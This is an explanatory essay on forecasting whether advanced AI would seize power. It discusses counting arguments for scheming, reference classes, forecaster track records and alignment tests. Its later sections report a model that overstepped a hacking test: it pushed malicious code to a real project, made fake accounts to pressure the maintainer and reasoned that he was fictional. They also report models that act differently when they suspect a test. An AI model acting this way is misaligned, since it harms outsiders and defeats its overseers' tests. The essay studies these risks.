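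If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, about one sequence of tosses in a million begins with a particular 20-bit program, and about one in a trillion begins with a particular 40-bit program. Shorter programs begin more sequences because they fix fewer of the bits. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, and a rule for addition takes far fewer, so counting programs this way predicts that a network will learn to add rather than memorize the answers.

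Hubinger thinks counting can also predict scheming. Suppose all the AIs need the same world knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their goals. Let an aligned goal take *a* bits to specify. A scheming program needs only the *l* bits that encode "pursue the following in the long term", and almost anything can follow. Bit sequences that lead to scheming then outnumber those that lead to an aligned goal by 2^(*a* − *l*) to one. The ratio is 1,024 to one in favour of scheming if *a* is 30 and *l* is 20, and 1,024 to one against if the two values are swapped.

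So the result depends on the two lengths, which depend on the programming language. In a language with a single word for "helpful", the aligned goal would be short. Hubinger believes the aligned goal is longer but didn't claim to have proved this for neural networks.

Carlsmith's own discussion of simplicity suggests that the difference could be small. If a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. A schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it needs to understand honesty to fake it. It would save only the parameters that connect the concept to what the AI pursues, and there may be very few of those.

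Belrose and Pope's side also objected that Hubinger's method makes short programs exponentially more probable than long ones, so it isn't an application of indifference. Nobody has shown that gradient descent favors short programs as strongly. Another commenter asked what counting contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

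A third option is to count settings of the parameters. Hubinger accepted this in principle but thought nobody understands parameters well enough to do it for scheming. Counting parameter settings has a big advantage over the other two options: engineers choose the distribution from which they draw a network's initial parameters, so a forecaster can look it up instead of assuming that every setting is equally likely. If gradient descent picked settings in proportion to their initial probability, the probabilities of AI goals would be well defined, just as probabilities for Bertrand's chord are once we know how the chord is drawn. Researchers have started to test whether gradient descent works this way.

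### How much room good networks take up

The *volume hypothesis* holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data fill much more space than those that don't. On this view, gradient descent finds good networks mainly because they fill so much of the space. One way to test this is *guess and check*, which draws parameters at random until a network gets the training examples right. Anyone who counts parameter settings to predict the result of training assumes that training works exactly this way.

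*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes how earlier tests disagreed. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check worked about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that it worked worse, and traced the earlier result to details of the setup. But they used no more than 32 training examples, because each additional example makes a lucky guess much rarer. Yang and colleagues used far more data and a method from molecular simulation, and found that in many cases typical networks did at least as well as those from gradient descent.

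Pakman and colleagues therefore looked at the range in between. Their networks learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing from 30, 300 or 600 small pictures. Each parameter could only be +1 or −1, so the smallest design, with 75,958 parameters, allowed 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ different networks. They explored these with an algorithm that moves from network to network and increasingly avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often, which let them estimate how many networks reach each level, even when such networks are extremely rare. In three network designs, the advantage of gradient descent over a random draw generally shrank as the number of training pictures grew.

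That could explain the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein used few examples and Yang and colleagues used many. It also suggests that counting parameter settings becomes a better guide to what training produces as the data grow. But modern AI systems train on far more data than 600 pictures and have far more than 76,000 parameters.

The width and depth of a network also affect how well guess and check works. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, which is possible in principle because the table has a simple underlying pattern. The paper proves that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignored the measurements. It also proves, for a narrower class of these networks,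 that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout, so its success in wide networks of this kind can't be due to how much room good solutions take up.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely a random draw from the initial distribution of parameters would be to land in the region around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same. (Belrose is also one of the main critics of counting goals.) They moved the network's parameters in a random direction until its outputs changed by a set amount, repeated this in many directions, and combined the distances into an estimate. Because the region extends very far in a few directions, which contribute most of its volume, they adjusted the method to try such directions more often.

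For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability was about one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to picking out one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. They also trained a network with 3.4 million parameters to classify photographs, and a poisoned version that did badly on new ones. The poisoned version ended up in a smaller region than the normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but its region was larger for much of training and became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose say they can't yet tell how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

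Their method also measures one region at a time. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that regions of one kind don't need to be large individually if there are very many of them. But the size of each region can easily matter more than the number of regions. A region that is twice as wide in every one of *N* directions has 2^*N* times the volume. Carlsmith's imaginary ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals to one would therefore be offset if the region for the other goal were twice as wide in only 100 of a network's billions of dimensions.

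These experiments measured whether networks do well on new examples of a task, not what goals the networks have. A schemer would also do well on new examples, because doing so would help it gain its developers' trust. So finding that training avoids memorisers is little help in deciding whether it avoids schemers. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates could one day help detect scheming, but they haven't tried this.

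A 2023 experiment that came up in the debate provides some evidence about simpler goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those few levels. However, the AI was much too simple to understand that it was in training, so it couldn't have schemed.

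### Bertrand's chord again

A forum post from May 2026 compares the goals of future AIs with Bertrand's chord problem, in which the probability depends on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed. According to the post, people who count AI goals describe a complicated mind by one feature that is easy to think about, as one might describe a chord by its midpoint. This may distort the proportions, as a Mercator map does when it makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The author thinks counting should make us uncertain about what AIs will want, but doubts it can show that disaster is very probable.

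One commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because friendly minds make up only a tiny part of the space of possible minds under almost any description. To make friendliness common, you would have to build a lot of specific information about it into the probabilities. The commenter imagined every possible setting of a gigantic network's parameters. A few would produce a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

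The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Someone who only counted sequences would be very surprised that mice have legs. But legs are useful, and evolution produced them without much difficulty.

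As an argument about probability, the commenter's reply runs into the same problem again, because "almost all ways of laying out the space" is also a count, and it depends on how we list the ways. Suppose we list ten. Nine ignore how people train AI and give friendly goals a probability of one in a million, while the tenth takes training into account and gives them one half. With equal credence in all ten, friendly goals have a probability of 5%. If we treat the nine as versions of a single approach and give it the same credence as the tenth, the probability is 25%. And if we know that people will train the AI, we have no reason to use the nine at all.

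One point in the reply doesn't depend on any count of measures, which is that a process containing no information about human interests would be unlikely to produce an AI that cared about them. But training contains a great deal of such information, because developers use human writing, human ratings and tasks that people want done. The commenter made up odds of one in 10^9,999 for a random network, but specifying an outcome that unlikely takes only about 33,000 yes-or-no choices, or four kilobytes of data. The commenter's own guess for a system after training was around 50%. Similarly, training produced Pythia 31M, a real network that a random draw would essentially never produce.

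SE Gyges makes this objection most forcefully in *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares arguments that AI doom is inevitable with creationist arguments that evolution could never find a working protein. In Gyges's view, people who make either argument calculate the chance of getting everything right in one random draw, and overlook that each step starts from something that already works.

This defeats the claim that AIs are almost certain to have hostile goals because hostile goals are so numerous. But training selects for what earns reward, as evolution selects for what helps organisms reproduce, and what earns reward may not be what people want. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster. The post on Bertrand's chord likewise says that we don't really know how hard it is to make training reliably produce AIs that don't want to kill us, the way evolution reliably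 produces legs. If raters reward an AI for leaving others free, but only in situations where it is too weak to do anything else, a tolerant AI and a patient one that wants lockout will both get full marks.

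## Predicting AI motives from past encounters

Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before. If powerful agents have usually left weaker ones alone, perhaps a powerful AI would too. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2022, argues along these lines. He thinks that even an AI whose goals conflict with ours is highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humanity, because agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three other arrangements:

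- *Mutualism*: each side benefits the other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys.
- *Conflict avoidance*: each side could harm the other but finds it cheaper to keep its distance. Divers swim away from jellyfish, and criminal gangs mostly look for new markets instead of trying to destroy each other.
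- *Indifference*: the stronger side hardly notices the weaker one, as with people and plankton.

Brennan-Marquez offers a parable about bees as an alternative to one of Bostrom's, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant. Around 10,000 BC, some learned bees warn that humans may one day reshape the world and wipe bees out. There is some risk, but they overestimate it because they overlook that humans will need them for pollination. He considers plankton the most plausible model for our relations with AI, and he accepts that indifference can be deadly. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might destroy civilisation without having anything against us.

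His case combines two arguments. The *base-rate argument* is that catastrophes make up a small share of past encounters between agents with conflicting goals, so we should expect a small share in encounters with AI too. The *parity argument* is that an AI's greater capability gives us no reason to expect a different share, because it makes avoidance, cooperation and elimination all easier. The base-rate argument depends on the parity argument because no past encounter involved anything as capable as the AI he has in mind.

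### When both options get cheaper

Brennan-Marquez doubts that people would exterminate jellyfish if they suddenly learned how to kill whole schools of them with electromagnetic energy, because the same advance might also give people easier ways to avoid being stung. He says the choice depends on which option is easier, and that greater capability is at least as likely to favour avoidance as extermination.

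He is right that the comparison matters more than the ability to eliminate a threat. But two options can both become cheaper while their ranking reverses. Suppose an AI wants to stop people from interfering with a project. It can either disempower them or work around them, and the costs, in invented units, are as follows:

| AI's capability | Cost of disempowering people | Cost of working around them |
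|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 10.5 |

An AI with capability *c* loses 100/*c* by disempowering people and 10 + 10/*c* by working around them. Both losses fall at every step, but disempowering people is the smaller loss once capability exceeds 9. The fixed 10 is the value of the land and energy that people go on using, which the AI gives up however capable it is.

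With other numbers, people would be safe. Suppose people also provide something worth 15 to the AI, which it can't replace and would lose by disempowering them. Its total loss from disempowering them is then 15 + 100/*c*, which is more than its loss from working around them at every capability in the table and beyond. So the parity argument depends on which losses stay fixed as capability grows, and we can't work that out just from knowing that an AI is very capable.

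Smallpox is a real case in which the ranking reversed. For most of history people had no way to eradicate the virus. Vaccination made smallpox easier to live with and eventually made eradication possible. But living with it meant vaccinating people every year, while eradication took a single campaign that cost about $300 million and has since saved more than $1 billion a year.

An AI that leaves people in control may also face a continuing risk that they will switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a self-interested AI that must choose between seizing power and staying cooperative when shutdown is possible. Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% a year. An AI with a five-year project has a 95% chance of finishing it, so it has little to fear from leaving people in control, but one with a century-long project has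 only a 37% chance.

In a revised version of the essay, Brennan-Marquez argues more modestly that capability alone gives no reason to expect catastrophes to become more common, and that without such a reason we should assume the historical pattern will continue. This appeal to symmetry fails even if greater capability is equally likely to raise or lower the share of catastrophes, because a rate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. If 2% of past encounters ended in catastrophe, and greater capability is equally likely to raise this share to 40% or reduce it to zero, the probability of catastrophe is 20%, ten times the historical rate.

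### The reference class problem

A forecaster might still want to start from the historical rate and adjust it. To do so, he has to decide which past cases to count, a set called the *reference class*.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In one of his examples, John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and we want to know whether he will live to sixty-one. Suppose 80% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but only 30% of people with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups, and the two frequencies give very different answers.

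The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who discussed this as the problem of the reference class, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, this would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if there were enough of them in the records. But there might be good records for Englishmen of his age and for tuberculosis patients, and none for people who are both. Neither of those classes is narrower than the other, since each includes people the other leaves out. The narrowest class for a superintelligent AI that meets humans has no past members.

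The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, not only for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Laplace's definition, for example, depends on how one lists the cases. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can escape the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then their theory gives no guidance about what to believe.

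Hájek responds that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. Smith has one probability of reaching sixty-one given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman, and another given that he has tuberculosis. These don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts. But an insurer still has to set a single price for Smith's life insurance. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't remove the difficulty, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

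### Different pasts, different forecasts

The choice of class makes an enormous difference to a forecast about AI:

| Past cases | What happened |
|---|---|
| All species alongside humans | About 900 recorded extinctions since 1500, among perhaps nine million species |
| Large mammals after humans arrived | Australia lost nearly nine tenths of its genera, the Americas over two thirds and Africa less than a fifth |
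| Other human species | None survives as a separate species |
| African societies facing industrial Europe | By 1914 European states ruled about 90% of the continent |
| New technologies | None has wiped out humanity or permanently disempowered it |

The extinction rate is about 0.01% if we count every species, but about 0.5% if we count only the 170,000 or so whose condition biologists have assessed. Most of the species in the larger count have never competed with humans for anything. Brennan-Marquez correctly points out that people avoid or are indifferent to far more ocean species than the total number of mammal species they have dealt with. But if biologists discovered another million kinds of plankton, the extinction rate would fall further without giving us any reason to worry less about AI.

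Large mammals are a more worrying reference class, though researchers disagree about how many of their extinctions were due to a changing climate. A common explanation for Africa's lower losses is that its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt to them. This might be reassuring if AI systems become powerful gradually, but much less so if they overtake us quickly.

Neanderthals and other human species came closest in this history to being our potential equals. They all disappeared after our species spread, for reasons still disputed. Neanderthals also interbred with our ancestors, and people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. So this case includes something like a merger in which one side contributed very little.

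An essay posted on LessWrong in January 2026, written with extensive help from AI, describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with precedents. Most of its opening examples involve human societies with unequal technology. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by allying with its discontented subjects. The East India Company began as a trading firm and acquired an army, tax revenue and control over large parts of India. Other examples include the Norman conquest and cancer.

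The essay collects cases that went badly, so it can't tell us how often such cases go badly. If twenty conquests are all there were among 25 encounters, the rate is 80%, but among 2,000 encounters it is 1%. The examples are better evidence about how a takeover might work. Cortés, for instance, didn't need to control many resources at the start, because he could turn existing divisions to his advantage. (The weaker side doesn't always lose, either. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent.)

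The record of new technologies supports the opposite conclusion. Laplace's rule of succession, which Huemer's method also yields, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case will be a catastrophe if none of the previous *n* were. If we list 100 past technologies, the probability that the next one is catastrophic is about 1%, but if we divide them more finely and list 1,000, it is about 0.1%. The list also couldn't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to count it. And technologies such as looms and vaccines have no aims of their own, so a list of them leaves out the feature of AI in question, its motives.

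Even a perfect count of catastrophes might not give a probability of lockout. Brennan-Marquez expects some forms of mutualism to resemble domestication, which he says need not be catastrophic, since Bengal cats no longer have to spend their energy looking for food. But an AI that kept people comfortable and never let them gain comparable power would still have locked them out. Bees and plankton also could never have rivalled humans, whatever humans did, so their survival is weak evidence of how a powerful agent treats others that might catch up with it.

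In past encounters, the effects of unequal power are also mixed with those of other causes. Smallpox and other diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas, so the conquests there don't show what better weapons and organisation would have achieved alone. Nobody can rerun those conquests without the diseases. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute deal with this problem by studying forecasts about Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play it again.

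### The outside view

Psychologists say a forecaster takes the *outside view* when he asks how similar cases turned out, and the *inside view* when he works from the details of the case at hand. The outside view has a good record in some areas. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. In a later experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with their present plans were not overly optimistic.

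Planners have used the same idea for large construction projects. In 2004 the planned budget for a tram line in Edinburgh was £320 million. Consultants looked at how far earlier rail projects had overrun their budgets, and advised that a budget of about £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The line eventually cost £776 million, so the outside view moved the estimate in the right direction but left it far too low.

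Students have finished many assignments, and cities have built many railways. With enough finished cases, statistics can help choose the reference class. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed choosing between classes the way statisticians choose between models, so that a narrower class has to fit the data better by enough to justify its extra complexity.

Suppose 12 of 40 past encounters ended badly. We could use a single rate of 30%, or divide the encounters by whether the two sides had very unequal technology. Say that 10 of the 20 unequal encounters ended badly, but only 2 of the 20 others. Under a standard rule, the Akaike information criterion, the division is worthwhile if it raises the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed results by more than 1. Here it raises it by about 4, so we should divide the encounters and use 50% for a very unequal one. But this method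 can't estimate how having an AI on one side changes the rate, because none of the 40 encounters involved one.

A forecaster who can't choose a class could average several. Suppose the rates are 0.01% for all species, 70% for large mammals and 1% for new technologies. Their plain average is about 24%. If he splits all species into land species and sea species, each with a rate of 0.01%, the average falls to about 18%. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. For the original three classes, that method gives 1.3%. The result therefore depends on how he lists the classes and which average he uses. Equal weights could easily feel natural because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever list they see.

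He would do better to give more weight to the reference classes that resemble AI in whatever makes agents exclude one another. To do that, he needs a view about the causes of exclusion, such as how quickly a rival could catch up or defend itself. His estimate then depends on the inside view as well as the frequencies.

### How forecasters have done on AI

People who are good at using base rates have found AI hard to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting events over short periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

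Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave to results that AI in fact achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
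| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

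The largest errors were about new mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd contrasts this with September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Earlier that summer, according to Alexander, top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 at 5%. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI.

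Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were fairly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills on which AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. According to Todd, forecasters also rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

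Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027* relied on a detailed story about how AI would speed up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

Todd traces many of his own errors to something very like a reference class problem. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one. Suppose some ability used to double every year and now doubles every six months. Over 18 months, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 on the old trend and 8 on the new one. Both trends are base rates, and they differ only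 in how much of the past they include.

These results measure what AI can do, so they don't test anyone's ability to predict its motives. Someone could forecast every mathematics score correctly and still be wrong about whether a powerful AI would exclude its rivals.

The forecasts of human extinction from the 2022 tournament depend on both whether sufficiently powerful AI arrives and what it would then do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that AI capable of causing extinction arrives by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it then does so. Faster progress might persuade him that such AI is certain to arrive by then. His estimate would double to 0.76%, but to reach 3% he would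 also have to change his mind about what the AI would do.

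## What tests of current models add

Tests of current models can offer evidence about what a future AI might do with power. Testers put a model in a situation where it would gain by deceiving people or exceeding its limits, and record what it does. No current model has had a real chance to shut everyone else out of power, so nobody has observed lockout directly. Testers instead look for behavior that might go with it, such as sabotage, resistance to shutdown or disregard for people who are in the way.

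### Updating on a reassuring result

Suppose testers give a model a long series of tasks with strict limits, and call the result reassuring only if it never exceeds any of them. A model that wants lockout has a 10% chance of managing this, and a model that wants openness or merger has a 40% chance. (Even well-meaning models usually fail, because one careless mistake is enough.)

By *Bayes' rule*, the new credence in a motive is its prior times the probability of the result under that motive, divided by the total probability of the result. If each motive starts at 1/3, a reassuring result reduces the credence in lockout to

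(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

Someone who started with 0.9 for lockout and 0.05 for each alternative would end up with

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.09/0.13 ≈ 0.69.

After the same test, one forecaster puts the probability of lockout at 11% and the other at 69%. The result was four times as probable under either alternative as under lockout, so it divides any forecaster's odds of lockout by four. Three independent results of this kind would lower the second forecaster's probability to about 12% and the first's to below 1%. With enough such evidence, it would hardly matter whether a forecaster had started from one third.

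A failure would be weaker evidence in this example. Its probability is 90% under lockout and 60% under the alternatives, so it would raise a credence of 1/3 only to 3/7, or about 43%.

The 10% and 40% are assumptions too, but experiments can partly check them. A developer can deliberately train some models to pursue bad aims and see how often they pass its tests, although such models may be easier to detect than one that acquired a bad aim by accident. The AI company Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning a failure to reliably act as developers intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It cites its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

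Some test results are reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. An AI that wanted to escape human control would have a motive to sabotage such research. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. Refusing openly is much less worrying than pretending to help, because people can see the refusal and give the work to someone else. But how much the absence of sabotage should lower anyone's credence in lockout depends on how likely a model with that motive would have been to attempt sabotage in these tests and be caught.

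### An attack on a real project

A much less reassuring result came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

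Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If it really believed this, the attack would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore recreated the situation just before the attack, with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

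After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also sometimes attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. So a forecaster can't learn much about an AI's motives by asking it whether it would shut people out.

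Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument it made about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model treated an ordinary invitation to contribute to the project, for instance, as a sign that someone had staged it. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the details of that training and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

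If they are right, the attack is poor evidence that Mythos 5 wants lockout for its own sake. It looks more like small-scale instrumental convergence, in which a harmful act serves an ordinary goal. A patient AI that wanted lockout would have had a reason not to attack, because getting caught could lead people to retrain it. If an attack is equally probable under all three motives, the credence in lockout stays at 1/3, but a forecaster should still become more confident that an AI with a harmless goal may hurt people who could help it reach that goal.

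The incident and others like it changed the developer's own assessment. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic updated on evidence, but nobody could reproduce the update with Bayes' rule. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the same "low" rating for the next version but calls marginal judgements of this kind "a function of vibes".

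### Why models differ

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a permitted target, but the model could also attack outsiders. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, with the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
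|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
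| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Differences between models don't by themselves refute the idea that an AI is a random draw from all possible minds, because random draws would differ too. But an AI with random desires would have no particular interest in the hidden data unless finding it served some other purpose, yet all these models worked hard at the challenge, presumably because training rewards finishing tasks. The same company released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within a few months of each other, and the two behaved very differently towards outsiders.

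XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether the newer Claude models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Either way, the difference most plausibly comes from what developers changed between versions. This is consistent with the evidence that training doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit its data. "A random mind" is therefore a poor description of what a laboratory produces, and a forecaster would do better to ask what a particular kind of training rewards.

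A forecaster can't simply use the average of the eight rates, about 14%, as the probability that the next model will attack. The newest Claude models have rates far below that average and GPT-6 Astra has one far above it, so the reference class problem arises again even among models from a single year.

The two zeros in the table also have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly declined to attack because it judged an attack harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations as GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles. OpenAI's two later models attacked more often, but it isn't clear how much of the increase came from greater ability.

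### When the model knows it is a test

In these challenges, Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often.

This matters because an AI that wants lockout has every reason to behave well while it thinks people are watching. Return to the strict test, in which a lockout-minded model has a 10% chance of a reassuring result and the others have 40%. Now suppose that a lockout-minded model sometimes recognises the test and then behaves exactly like the others. If it recognises the test half the time, its chance of a reassuring result rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 25%. A reassuring result then has these effects:

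| How often a lockout-minded model recognises the test | Its chance of a reassuring result | Credence in lockout, starting from 1/3 | Credence in lockout, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 11% | 69% |
| Half the time | 25% | 24% | 85% |
| 95% of the time | 38.5% | 32.5% | 89.7% |
| Always | 40% | 33.3% | 90% |

At 95%, the test provides almost no evidence about lockout, so both forecasters' credences barely change. Running more tests would hardly help, because the model would probably recognise those too. A pass could even slightly raise the credence in lockout. If a scheming model takes more care than an honest one, and passes 95% of the time when the honest one passes 90%, the credence rises from 33.3% to about 34.5%.

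The recognition rates in the table are only illustrations. A model that suspects a test hasn't necessarily recognised it, and a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. To know how far to discount a good result, we need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But these percentages don't show how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse.

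Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks the people in a test are fictional may attack them, as a player might in a video game, but leave real people alone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that he was simulated.

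Records of what models did when they really had internet access avoid part of this problem. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing, for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, and no others of similar or worse severity. In all four, testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

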